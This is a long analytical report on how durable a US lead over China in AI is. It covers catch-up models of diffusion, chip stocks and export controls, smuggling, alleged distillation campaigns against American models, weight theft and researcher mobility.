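A six-month lead can take 12 months to close, because diffusion slows as the follower catches up. Gan's formula for the catch-up time comes from the follower's speed, a + δG, where a is the monthly progress from its own research, G is the remaining gap and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader stops, each unit of gap closed lowers that speed by δ, so the speed decays exponentially at rate δ. It starts at a(1 + u), where u is the value of δG/a when the leader stops, and reaches a when the follower draws level. That decay takes ln(1 + u)/δ months.

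If the follower was keeping pace before the stop, the lead in months is the gap divided by the follower's speed, or G/(a + δG). Dividing the catch-up time by this lead gives (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u. This ratio is 1 when nothing leaks, because the follower then never slows down. It is 2 when u is about 3.9. At that value, diffusion supplies u/(1 + u), or about 80 percent, of the follower's progress at the moment the leader stops, which is Gan's figure.

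The formula turns the measured leads into catch-up times, if we know how much of China's progress comes from diffusion.

| Lead when the leader stops | No diffusion | Diffusion supplies half | Diffusion supplies 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8.3 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 11 months | 16 months |

Nobody has measured that share. Gan's 80 percent rests on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and he says his figures aren't estimates of what the two countries can do. His answer also changes a lot with the lead. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, diffusion would supply 94 percent of the follower's progress with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead.

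The catch-up time affects how much the leader needs an agreement. In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader alone stops for 12 months to work on safety, and to 27 percent if both stop. Persuading the follower to join a 12-month pause would therefore lower the risk by only two percentage points, so the leader should offer little for it. The follower's restraint becomes valuable when the leader wants to pause for longer than the catch-up time. If the true catch-up time is seven months, the follower's restraint matters for much shorter pauses. All this assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk is 94 percent if only the leader pauses.

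### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down can keep a smaller lead indefinitely. If it advances at a steady speed v, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ, where diffusion and the follower's own research together match the leader's speed. In the simple example with a gap of 100 units, the leader normally moves at 16.6 units a month and the follower's own research adds 3.4. If the leader halves its speed, the gap shrinks towards 37. The follower never overtakes it, but the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped falls from 12 months to under seven, which leaves the leader much less room to stop later.

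Gan's condition for being overtaken follows from the same formula. If the leader's speed, v, is lower than the speed of the follower's own research, a, the gap would settle below zero, so the follower eventually passes the leader. In the simple example, this happens when the leader drops below about a fifth of its normal speed. If the leader advances at two units a month, the follower overtakes it after about 18 months. The leader can avoid this only by reaching the end of the race first.

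The threshold of roughly 0.9 percent of compute in Gan's fuller simulation comes from the same condition. In that simulation, the critical speed is about 13 percent of the leader's full speed. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, reaching that speed takes only 1.7 percent of the compute the leader normally uses for research, or about 0.9 percent of all its compute.

That low threshold depends on the follower being very weak. Gan points out that in his main example, the follower's own research equals what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. Chinese developers have fewer chips than American ones, but probably not 60 times fewer. If they use their chips about as well as the Americans do, they do more of their own research than Gan's follower and would catch up sooner.

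Gan also varies the strength of the follower while keeping the lead at six months. When his research speeds are converted into compute with the square-root rule, a follower with about 7 percent of the leader's compute catches up in 9.1 months, and one with about 18 percent catches up in 7.6 months. A follower with half the leader's compute needs no diffusion to keep pace and catches up in six months. The share of compute that the leader must keep devoting to research also rises, from 0.9 percent in the main example to nearly 4 percent against the follower with 7 percent of the leader's compute and 25 percent against the one with half.

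The United States could lengthen the catch-up time by slowing either diffusion to China or China's own research. In Gan's main example, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months. If the follower were stronger and got less of its progress from diffusion, preventing leaks would help less and limits on chips would matter more.

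## How durable the advantage in computing power is

Limits on chips slow China's own research only while China can't make or buy enough compute elsewhere. How long that lasts depends on how soon it can get more chips, because it can't copy compute the way it can copy a training method.

Old chips also soon become a small part of the world's computing power, even though they still run. Nvidia began shipping its H100 in 2022. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue and the newer B300 brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 60 percent of all the compute ever sold is less than a year old, and a country that held 10 percent of the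 world's AI compute and got no more chips would hold about 4 percent after a year and 1.6 percent after two.

The installed stock of chips is therefore an advantage for a year or two at most. Yearly production changes more slowly, because factories for chips and memory take years to build. The machines that print chips are the hardest part to replace. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep the most advanced ones from China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own until after 2030.

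### The installed stock

AI computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

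The 5 percent leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at about 3 percent of the world's stock, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about an eighth of the world's compute, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk writer got nearly the same number from how much compute Chinese companies seem to need, but admits to a good deal of guessing.

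| Compute counted as Chinese | Share of the world's stock | Advantage of the five American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally or made in China | Just over 5% | About 13 to 1 |
| The same plus smuggled chips | About 8% | About 8 to 1 |
| The same plus chips rented abroad | About 12% | About 6 to 1 |

Anthropic claimed in its May paper that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. It credited this figure to "one study" and didn't explain the method. But 11 lies between the ratio above that counts smuggled chips and the one that doesn't, so it is about what we should expect if tighter controls ended renting and much of the smuggling.

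Other estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million by the end of 2025. That is only a threefold advantage in the number of chips, but the American ones are more powerful. Epoch AI's newest estimate, based on customs records, is that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about seven to one. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports an official Chinese total of 788 exaflops by June 2025, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents at the H100's rated speed.

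### Yearly production

Anthropic also wrote that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. These figures match the high case in Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations article that opposes selling better chips to China. That case assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In the median case Huawei makes half as many, and its compute is under 3 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027.

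Epoch AI built its own model of Huawei's supplies and got a similar result. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's share of this computing power is just under 4 percent, or 6 percent at the upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range. Counting other American chips would widen the gap. Broadcom shipped about two million H100-equivalents of Google's own chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Epoch expects from Huawei in the whole year. China's other chipmakers are smaller than Huawei.

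These comparisons use the chips' rated speed. The real gap is probably wider, because Nvidia's software gets more out of each chip. But a trained model's speed often depends on how fast the chip can read from memory, where Huawei is less far behind. Epoch estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made memory in 2028, it would ship about 1 percent of Nvidia's processing power but 3.2 percent of its memory bandwidth. China's disadvantage is therefore smaller for running models than for training them.

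### Memory and lithography

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese factories can probably make enough processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions a year for Huawei if it gave Huawei all its advanced capacity. But CXMT, China's main memory maker, has only begun to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls on memory took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips it expects from Huawei that year, it expects half to have a slower kind of memory and only about 240,000 to have Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

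If Huawei had no stockpile and used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026. Nvidia also gets 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so the total gap would be about 200-fold. In 2028 the two factors would be 11 and 9, for a gap of about 100-fold. China's own production is therefore catching up, though from very far behind. But Huawei's total output relative to Nvidia's would fall from nearly 4 percent in 2026 to about 1 percent in 2028, because in 2026 it still has foreign and slower memory to add.

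By 2028 the processor becomes the larger problem because of lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which cost over $100 million each. Without Dutch and American restrictions, China would have received its first in 2019, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. SMIC prints with older machines in repeated passes, which is slower and costlier, and it fits about half as many transistors per unit of area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking processors on top of each other, but it doesn't plan to do this in its AI chips until 2030. Nvidia expects to stack its processors in 2028, with finer circuits.

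Even if Chinese memory production grows 18-fold by the end of 2030, Epoch calculates that Huawei would make only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, which is less than Nvidia makes in 2026. So Nvidia's lead in production would still be more than four years. But the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's might have begun to shrink. Epoch expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If that doubled by 2030, Huawei's output would rise from 1 percent of Nvidia's to between 6 and 9 percent.

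The advantage also depends on allies. Nvidia relies on Taiwanese factories, Dutch chipmaking machines and mostly Korean memory, so a war over Taiwan could destroy much of the advantage. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to such shocks as the United States, but such a war would hurt both.

### How compute gets around the controls

Smuggling is the best-documented leak. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Public allegations of smuggling through the end of 2025 add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, though the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Combining this with evidence from China's grey market, it estimates the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from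 290,000 to 1.6 million. In September 2026 it added evidence from trade records, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports.

Smugglers have to bring in more chips every year to keep China's share steady. Epoch's estimates suggest that they tripled the flow from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to about 480,000 in 2025, slightly faster than the growth in new AI compute worldwide. To keep up with a market that grows 2.5-fold a year, they would have to bring in about 1.2 million in 2026, while American prosecutors are breaking up some of the largest known operations.

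Chinese companies can also use American chips in foreign data centres. Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models this way in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House passed a bill to change this in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute is involved. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a ceiling, but it is several times what China owns. This uncertainty affects the estimate of the American advantage more than the uncertainty about smuggling does. It matters less in a crisis, though, because Washington could order the companies under its jurisdiction to cut off Chinese customers.

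Licensed sales could have become the largest leak. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far better chip than any it had been allowed to sell there before. Rules issued in January let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. But few have arrived. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still called H200 shipments highly uncertain in August, partly because Beijing was favouring domestic chips.

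### Whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls point to the production figures. In testimony for the Hudson Institute in June 2026, Feith said that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as China's best and that the controls were a significant reason. McGuire notes that Nvidia used to earn 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China. If China had kept a similar share of the world's AI compute, it would have at least twice the 10 percent that Epoch finds. The shortage affects Chinese developers. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

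Critics answer that the controls have handed Huawei a protected market. Nvidia claimed 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls and had 55 percent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since put the company's share at zero. TrendForce expects Chinese companies to take nearly 90 percent of the country's high-end market in 2026. The investment research firm Bernstein, cited by Forkast, expects domestic production capacity to exceed Chinese demand by 2028.

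This is consistent with Epoch's estimate of 1 percent of Nvidia's output in the same year, because China can supply its whole market and still have very little compute if the market is small. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, whereas Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend so little because they can't get chips. If so, demand would rise with supply, and the surplus Bernstein predicts may never appear.

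It is harder to tell how much of the substitution would have happened without the controls. China began its large subsidies for chipmaking years before them, and IFP, a think tank that supports the controls, argues that Beijing would reserve part of its market for Huawei whatever Washington sold. Events since have partly supported this. China had refused a weaker Nvidia chip, and in December 2025, just after Washington approved the H200, McGuire dismissed that refusal as almost certainly a negotiating tactic to win access to better chips. But Chinese companies have ordered few H200s too. Beijing seems willing to accept less compute now in exchange for independence later, which suggests that selling more chips wouldn't have stopped Huawei. The controls probably did speed up the work on software, though, since Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia's chips have to fix the problems in Huawei's,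 and each fix makes the next chip easier to use.

Critics also argue that a shortage of compute pushes developers to use it more efficiently. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) lists better software and algorithms among the main ways around the controls, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes compute-efficient Chinese models that run on Chinese chips. Anthropic replies that developers find efficient methods by running experiments, which need compute. Once both sides know an efficient method, it also helps the side with more chips. Still, China trails the United States by four to eight months in models, though it has perhaps a sixth to an eighth of the compute. Either its developers use chips very well or they get a lot from American work. Either way, a large advantage in compute has given the United States a fairly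 short lead in models.

### Chips as an offer

Compute suits a bargain better than knowledge does, because the leader can deliver it in instalments and stop. Suppose the United States sold China a million H100-equivalents a year in exchange for inspections, and China expelled the inspectors after the third delivery. China would keep the chips, but if the world's compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, their share of it would fall to about a sixth of its original level within two years. A shared training method would keep its value unless a better one replaced it.

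This is much less true of the machines that make chips. A lithography machine produces chips for many years, although it needs parts and servicing that the seller can withhold. High-bandwidth memory is somewhere in between. It ages with the chip that contains it, but while memory is China's main shortage, each stack lets Huawei finish a chip it couldn't otherwise make.

If each instalment were a fixed number of chips, the gap would grow, as it does with cash payments in Stafford and Trager's model, and China could foresee that the United States would lose its reason to keep selling. A million H100-equivalents is about 4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 but only about 1 percent of the output Epoch expects in 2028. The United States could avoid this by selling enough to keep the ratio between the two countries' supplies fixed. If Nvidia and Huawei are treated as the only suppliers, it could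 keep a ratio of ten to one by selling China about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026, since (23 − 1.3)/(0.88 + 1.3) is about 10. In 2028 it would have to sell about eight million. American companies would want those chips themselves, and the January rules already require officials to refuse a sale that would take supply from American customers.

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that Beijing wants to trade minerals for American technology only until it can make that technology itself. Epoch's figures suggest that is some years away, so an American offer of chips should keep its value until about 2028 and might lose some of it after that.

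The argument for trading a lead before it shrinks is therefore weak for compute. If the production gap widens until 2028, the United States gives up little by waiting, apart from the danger of the race in the meantime. It may also have little that it is willing to sell and China wants to buy. China isn't interested in H200s, and the United States relies on the newest chips, memory and lithography machines to stay ahead.

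## How algorithms, model weights and researchers cross borders

The United States can stop a shipment of chips at a port much more easily than it can stop a training method that a researcher remembers or a finished model that fits on a few hard drives. Methods and models reach China through published papers and weights, distillation, researchers who change jobs, and theft. Some of these routes take a day and others take years, so what the United States can get in return for sharing its knowledge depends on how soon China would obtain it anyway.

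### Papers and open weights

A rival that reads a paper gets the idea but still has to do the engineering, which can take months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, even though they had limited public information.

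Rivals can also learn from a product whose method is secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI didn't explain how it had trained o1, but several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute. One of them, the Chinese company DeepSeek, released R1 four months after o1 with a paper describing its method, which OpenAI's American rivals could also read. Epoch AI suspects that laboratories tried harder once o1 had shown that such a model was possible, as runners did after the first four-minute mile.

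American companies now publish less than they used to. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its design and the compute used to train it. But a company can't sell a model without showing what it can do, and rivals learn from that alone which directions are worth pursuing.

Copying a method still takes time. Epoch AI notes that even a company that understood a new model on the day of its release would need to do its own training run, which might take three months. It would also have to run experiments to learn which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy recipes. Some methods also bring the most benefit to the country with more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, saves more compute in larger training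 runs.

Open weights involve no such delay, because anyone can download them on release day. In 2023 they flowed mainly from the United States to China. 01.AI, for example, based its first model on the design of Meta's Llama. Since then the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* explains that Western companies can lawfully learn from those models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals to train on their models' answers. Some of what Chinese developers took from American models may therefore be coming back to American developers.

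This exchange could shrink. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. But companies often change their minds about whether to release models openly. Epoch AI notes that Meta and Alibaba have moved towards closed models, while Baidu dropped its commitment to them after DeepSeek's success.

### What American companies say about distillation

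A company can distil a model without seeing its weights, using only the model's answers. American laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. They object when competitors distil their models without permission, which competitors usually do through accounts that hide their identity.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). About four fifths of the exchanges were MiniMax's. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says it used technical records to trace the accounts, in DeepSeek's case to particular researchers. By September the numbers were much larger, according to Anthropic's *Detecting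 and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
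| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Anthropic also named SenseTime, which it says bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, though not all of them were training data. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and gave the customers Claude's answers.

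Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued that the three companies on the February list were there because they were all independent laboratories short of good data. The September list weakens that explanation because it includes Alibaba and Xiaomi, which are large companies with plenty of users.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA also accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies said that the Chinese government was probably aware, but they gave no direct evidence that it directed the companies, according to *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (SecureWorld, 2026). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling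 models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale.

Most replies to the distillation accusations have come from Beijing. Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Alibaba had not answered a June inquiry from the Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

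The Chinese commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but in the same statement called distillation widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The denial is hard to believe in full, because some Chinese researchers have published accounts of doing it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports. In one paper from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 to make training material. These small, open projects show that answers from American models have been used to train Chinese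 ones, but they don't prove that the large covert campaigns took place.

Chinese officials took a softer line in private. When American officials complained in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to an American official. The Chinese side made no firm commitments.

### How much distillation explains

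An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The company and government disclosures can't settle this, because they give the number of exchanges but not how much those exchanges contributed to the finished models.

Nathan Lambert, who trains open models in the United States, made an early estimate of distillation's effect in the Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* If each exchange in Anthropic's February report contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (fragments of words), Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Lambert's own team had used 20 billion for a similar stage of training, so the larger amount was enough to improve a model noticeably. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000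 exchanges would make almost no difference. He didn't consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' abilities, and he doubted that anyone could easily measure its effect in months.

The volumes have since grown about twelvefold, and DeepSeek's about eightyfold, so Lambert's verdict on DeepSeek may be out of date. His main reason for scepticism still applies. The best models now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. A company can't get those attempts from another model. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a developer at the American company Zyphra, which also distils, says that copied data mostly gives a model a starting point for reinforcement learning, which then produces the big gains.

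Epoch AI asks whether distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Its best evidence is an experiment in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers from its R1 model. R1 scored 97 percent on a set of mathematics problems and 72 percent on a set of advanced science questions. A student model about a fifth of R1's size scored 93 percent in mathematics but only 49 percent in science, and one about a twenty-fifth of R1's size scored 84 and 34 percent. A small model can therefore copy a narrow skill with little compute, but it loses much of the teacher's broader knowledge.

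From this and a few weaker comparisons, Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute severalfold but doesn't close it. If distillation makes Chinese compute go three times as far, we can treat that as a threefold gain in effective capability. The gain is worth 12 × log₁₀ 3, or nearly six months, if effective capability grows tenfold a year, and about three months if it grows a hundredfold. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that all diffusion from American laboratories is worth about seven months, so three to six months for distillation alone is possible but probably on the high side. "Several" may not mean three, and a saving on a model's size may not apply to the rest of its development.

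Another approach is to look for traces of distillation in the models themselves. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* checks how similar different models' answers are and whether a model misidentifies itself. It found strong signs of distillation in most well-known models, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. This method can't show which model was copied from which, and two models can resemble each other because they were trained on the same web pages.

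Anthropic's new defences might have given a cleaner test of whether distillation is the main reason for China's progress. The company says early evidence shows a drop of 90 to 99 percent in the data distillers collect, according to IBTimes UK. If China's progress depended mainly on distillation, the American lead should grow over the following months. But DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra instead, so the test may never have taken place. Those reports rest largely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published technical evidence for them.

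Distillation seems to be fast. The American agencies say that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 on 16 July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot used Fable 5's answers within about five weeks of its release. That is too little time to build a large model from scratch, and it fits the view that distillation matters mostly in the last stages of training.

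A leader can protect a model from distillation by not selling access to it. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it hasn't offered to the general public. But the company loses sales by withholding a model, and doing so doesn't prevent theft of the weights.

### Stolen methods and stolen weights

The best-known American prosecution for stealing AI secrets concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account while he was setting up a company in China. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files described Google's chips and the software that runs its AI data centres, but didn't include model weights.

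The case also shows that the law moves more slowly than AI development. Almost three years passed between the last of the copying and the verdict, and by then Google had newer chips. A conviction may deter other engineers, but it can't recover what was taken. Prosecutors can also pursue only the thefts that somebody notices. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where staff discussed their technology, and the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in 2024. OpenAI believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

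Stealing weights is harder, but it gives the thief a working product. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which a thief could copy in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Once copied, weights can spread quickly. Meta gave the first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted its weights online about a week later.

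RAND's main study of model weight theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), lists 38 ways an attacker could steal them, including bribing staff and exploiting software flaws. It also describes five levels of security. The highest should withstand the most capable states even when they make a theft a top priority, and RAND thought companies would need government help to reach it.

Some laboratories have tightened their security since. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter protection for model weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Such limits work because weights are large. At one megabit per second, a terabyte takes about three months to copy, which gives defenders time to notice. But Anthropic designed these measures mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and it didn't claim that they would stop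 the most capable intelligence services.

Stolen weights close the gap at once because they contain the result of all the leader's research and training. The thief needs only enough chips to run the model. To benefit from a stolen method, the thief must first run its own experiments and train its own model.

However, a method can be worth more than weights in the long run. In Gan's simple example, the leader is 100 units ahead and still moving at its normal speed. If the follower steals the leader's newest weights, the gap falls to zero. But the follower's own research is still slow, so the gap grows back to 55 units after six months and nearly 80 after a year.

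If the follower instead steals a method that makes its own research 50 percent faster, it adds 5.1 units a month rather than 3.4. The gap falls only from 100 to 93 in six months, and it eventually settles at about 87. But after about 16 months, the gap is smaller than if the follower had stolen the weights.

This comparison probably understates what weights are worth. A country that holds them can distil the model without limit, train it further, and use it to speed up its own research. The comparison also assumes that a method is still useful after 16 months, and many won't be. But it shows why a single theft of weights wouldn't end the American lead unless it came at a decisive moment, such as just before a war, or the thief repeated it with each new model.

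### Researchers

A researcher who changes jobs brings unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed. Companies can forbid former staff to take documents, but the staff still remember what they learned. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, doesn't enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. Chinese companies also recruit from American laboratories. In December 2025 Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist.

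Pay, however, mostly favors working in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for prices. Epoch AI suspects this is one reason the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been working at American institutions in 2019 were still at one.

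But fewer researchers now need to leave China. MacroPolo, a research group, recorded where people with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, took their first degrees and where they worked.

| Authors at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |

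In three years, the American lead over China in share of working researchers fell from 48 percentage points to 14. If the trend had continued, China would have drawn level in early 2024. More than half of the researchers who wrote the most highly rated papers still worked in the United States in 2022. These figures are four years old, and conference papers are an imperfect guide to who builds the best models, since the leading American laboratories publish little.

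DeepSeek shows how far a Chinese laboratory can get with people trained in China. In 2025 the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on its papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. DeepSeek may not be typical, because it prefers to hire young graduates of Chinese universities. But according to Interconnects, Chinese and American laboratories have similar access to talent, and even Anthropic, which has an interest in stressing the American lead, calls Chinese talent world-class.

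The United States therefore has a smaller lead in people than in chips, and much of that lead comes from Chinese researchers who chose to move there. It could lose some of these researchers through its own visa rules, even if China did nothing.

### How fast each part erodes, and what it would fetch

The table gives the rough time a rival needs to get each kind of knowledge without the leader's consent. "Measured" means somebody has observed the time, sometimes in only one case. "Estimated" means it follows from other figures, and "guessed" means it is a judgment based on little data.

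| Knowledge | How it reaches the rival | Rough time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms in a published paper | Reproduction | 7 months | Measured once (AlphaFold 2) |
| Secret algorithms in a released product | Independent rediscovery, leaks | 4 months | Measured once (o1 to R1) |
| Secret algorithms in an unreleased product | Hiring, espionage | 1 to 2 years | Guessed |
| Open weights | Download | Same day | Measured |
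| Some abilities of a released closed model | Distillation | 1 to 3 months | Estimated from alleged campaigns |
| Closed weights | Theft | Hours to weeks once a thief gets in, but how often that happens is unknown | Estimated |
| One researcher's know-how | A new job | 3 to 12 months | Guessed |
| The lead in number of researchers | Training at home, returning researchers | Probably gone already | Estimated from the 2019–2022 trend |
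| The lead in the very best researchers | The same | 5 years or more | Guessed |

Most of these times are shorter than or about equal to the current American lead of four to eight months. That makes methods a poor thing to bargain with. Suppose a method stays useful for two years before a better one replaces it. If China would get it in six months anyway, an American offer to share it today gives China only six more months of use, a quarter of the method's useful life, so China would promise little in return.

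The leader also loses little by sharing such a method if it waits until the method is about to leak. If a method takes six months to leak and the United States shares it after five, China gains one month. If the United States shares every method on the day it invents it, China gains six months on each, and the part of the American lead that comes from methods disappears. The leader can therefore limit its loss by agreeing to share methods after a delay slightly shorter than the time they take to leak, as in Stafford and Trager's bargain, where the leader shares only older discoveries. It could still get something small in return, such as an exchange of safety tests.

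Chinese companies can already buy covert access to released models from resellers at a fraction of the official price, according to the American agencies' account in SecureWorld, so Beijing would have little reason to make concessions for a licence. A licence would at least be reliable, and it would spare Chinese companies the cost of replacing banned accounts. If Anthropic's defences work as well as the company says and other laboratories adopt them, covert access will become more expensive and a licence more valuable. For now, China would probably concede more for access to models that American companies withhold, such as Mythos, than for anything else in the table except the newest weights, which Washington is least willing to share.

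## Whether AI-driven research makes a lead grow

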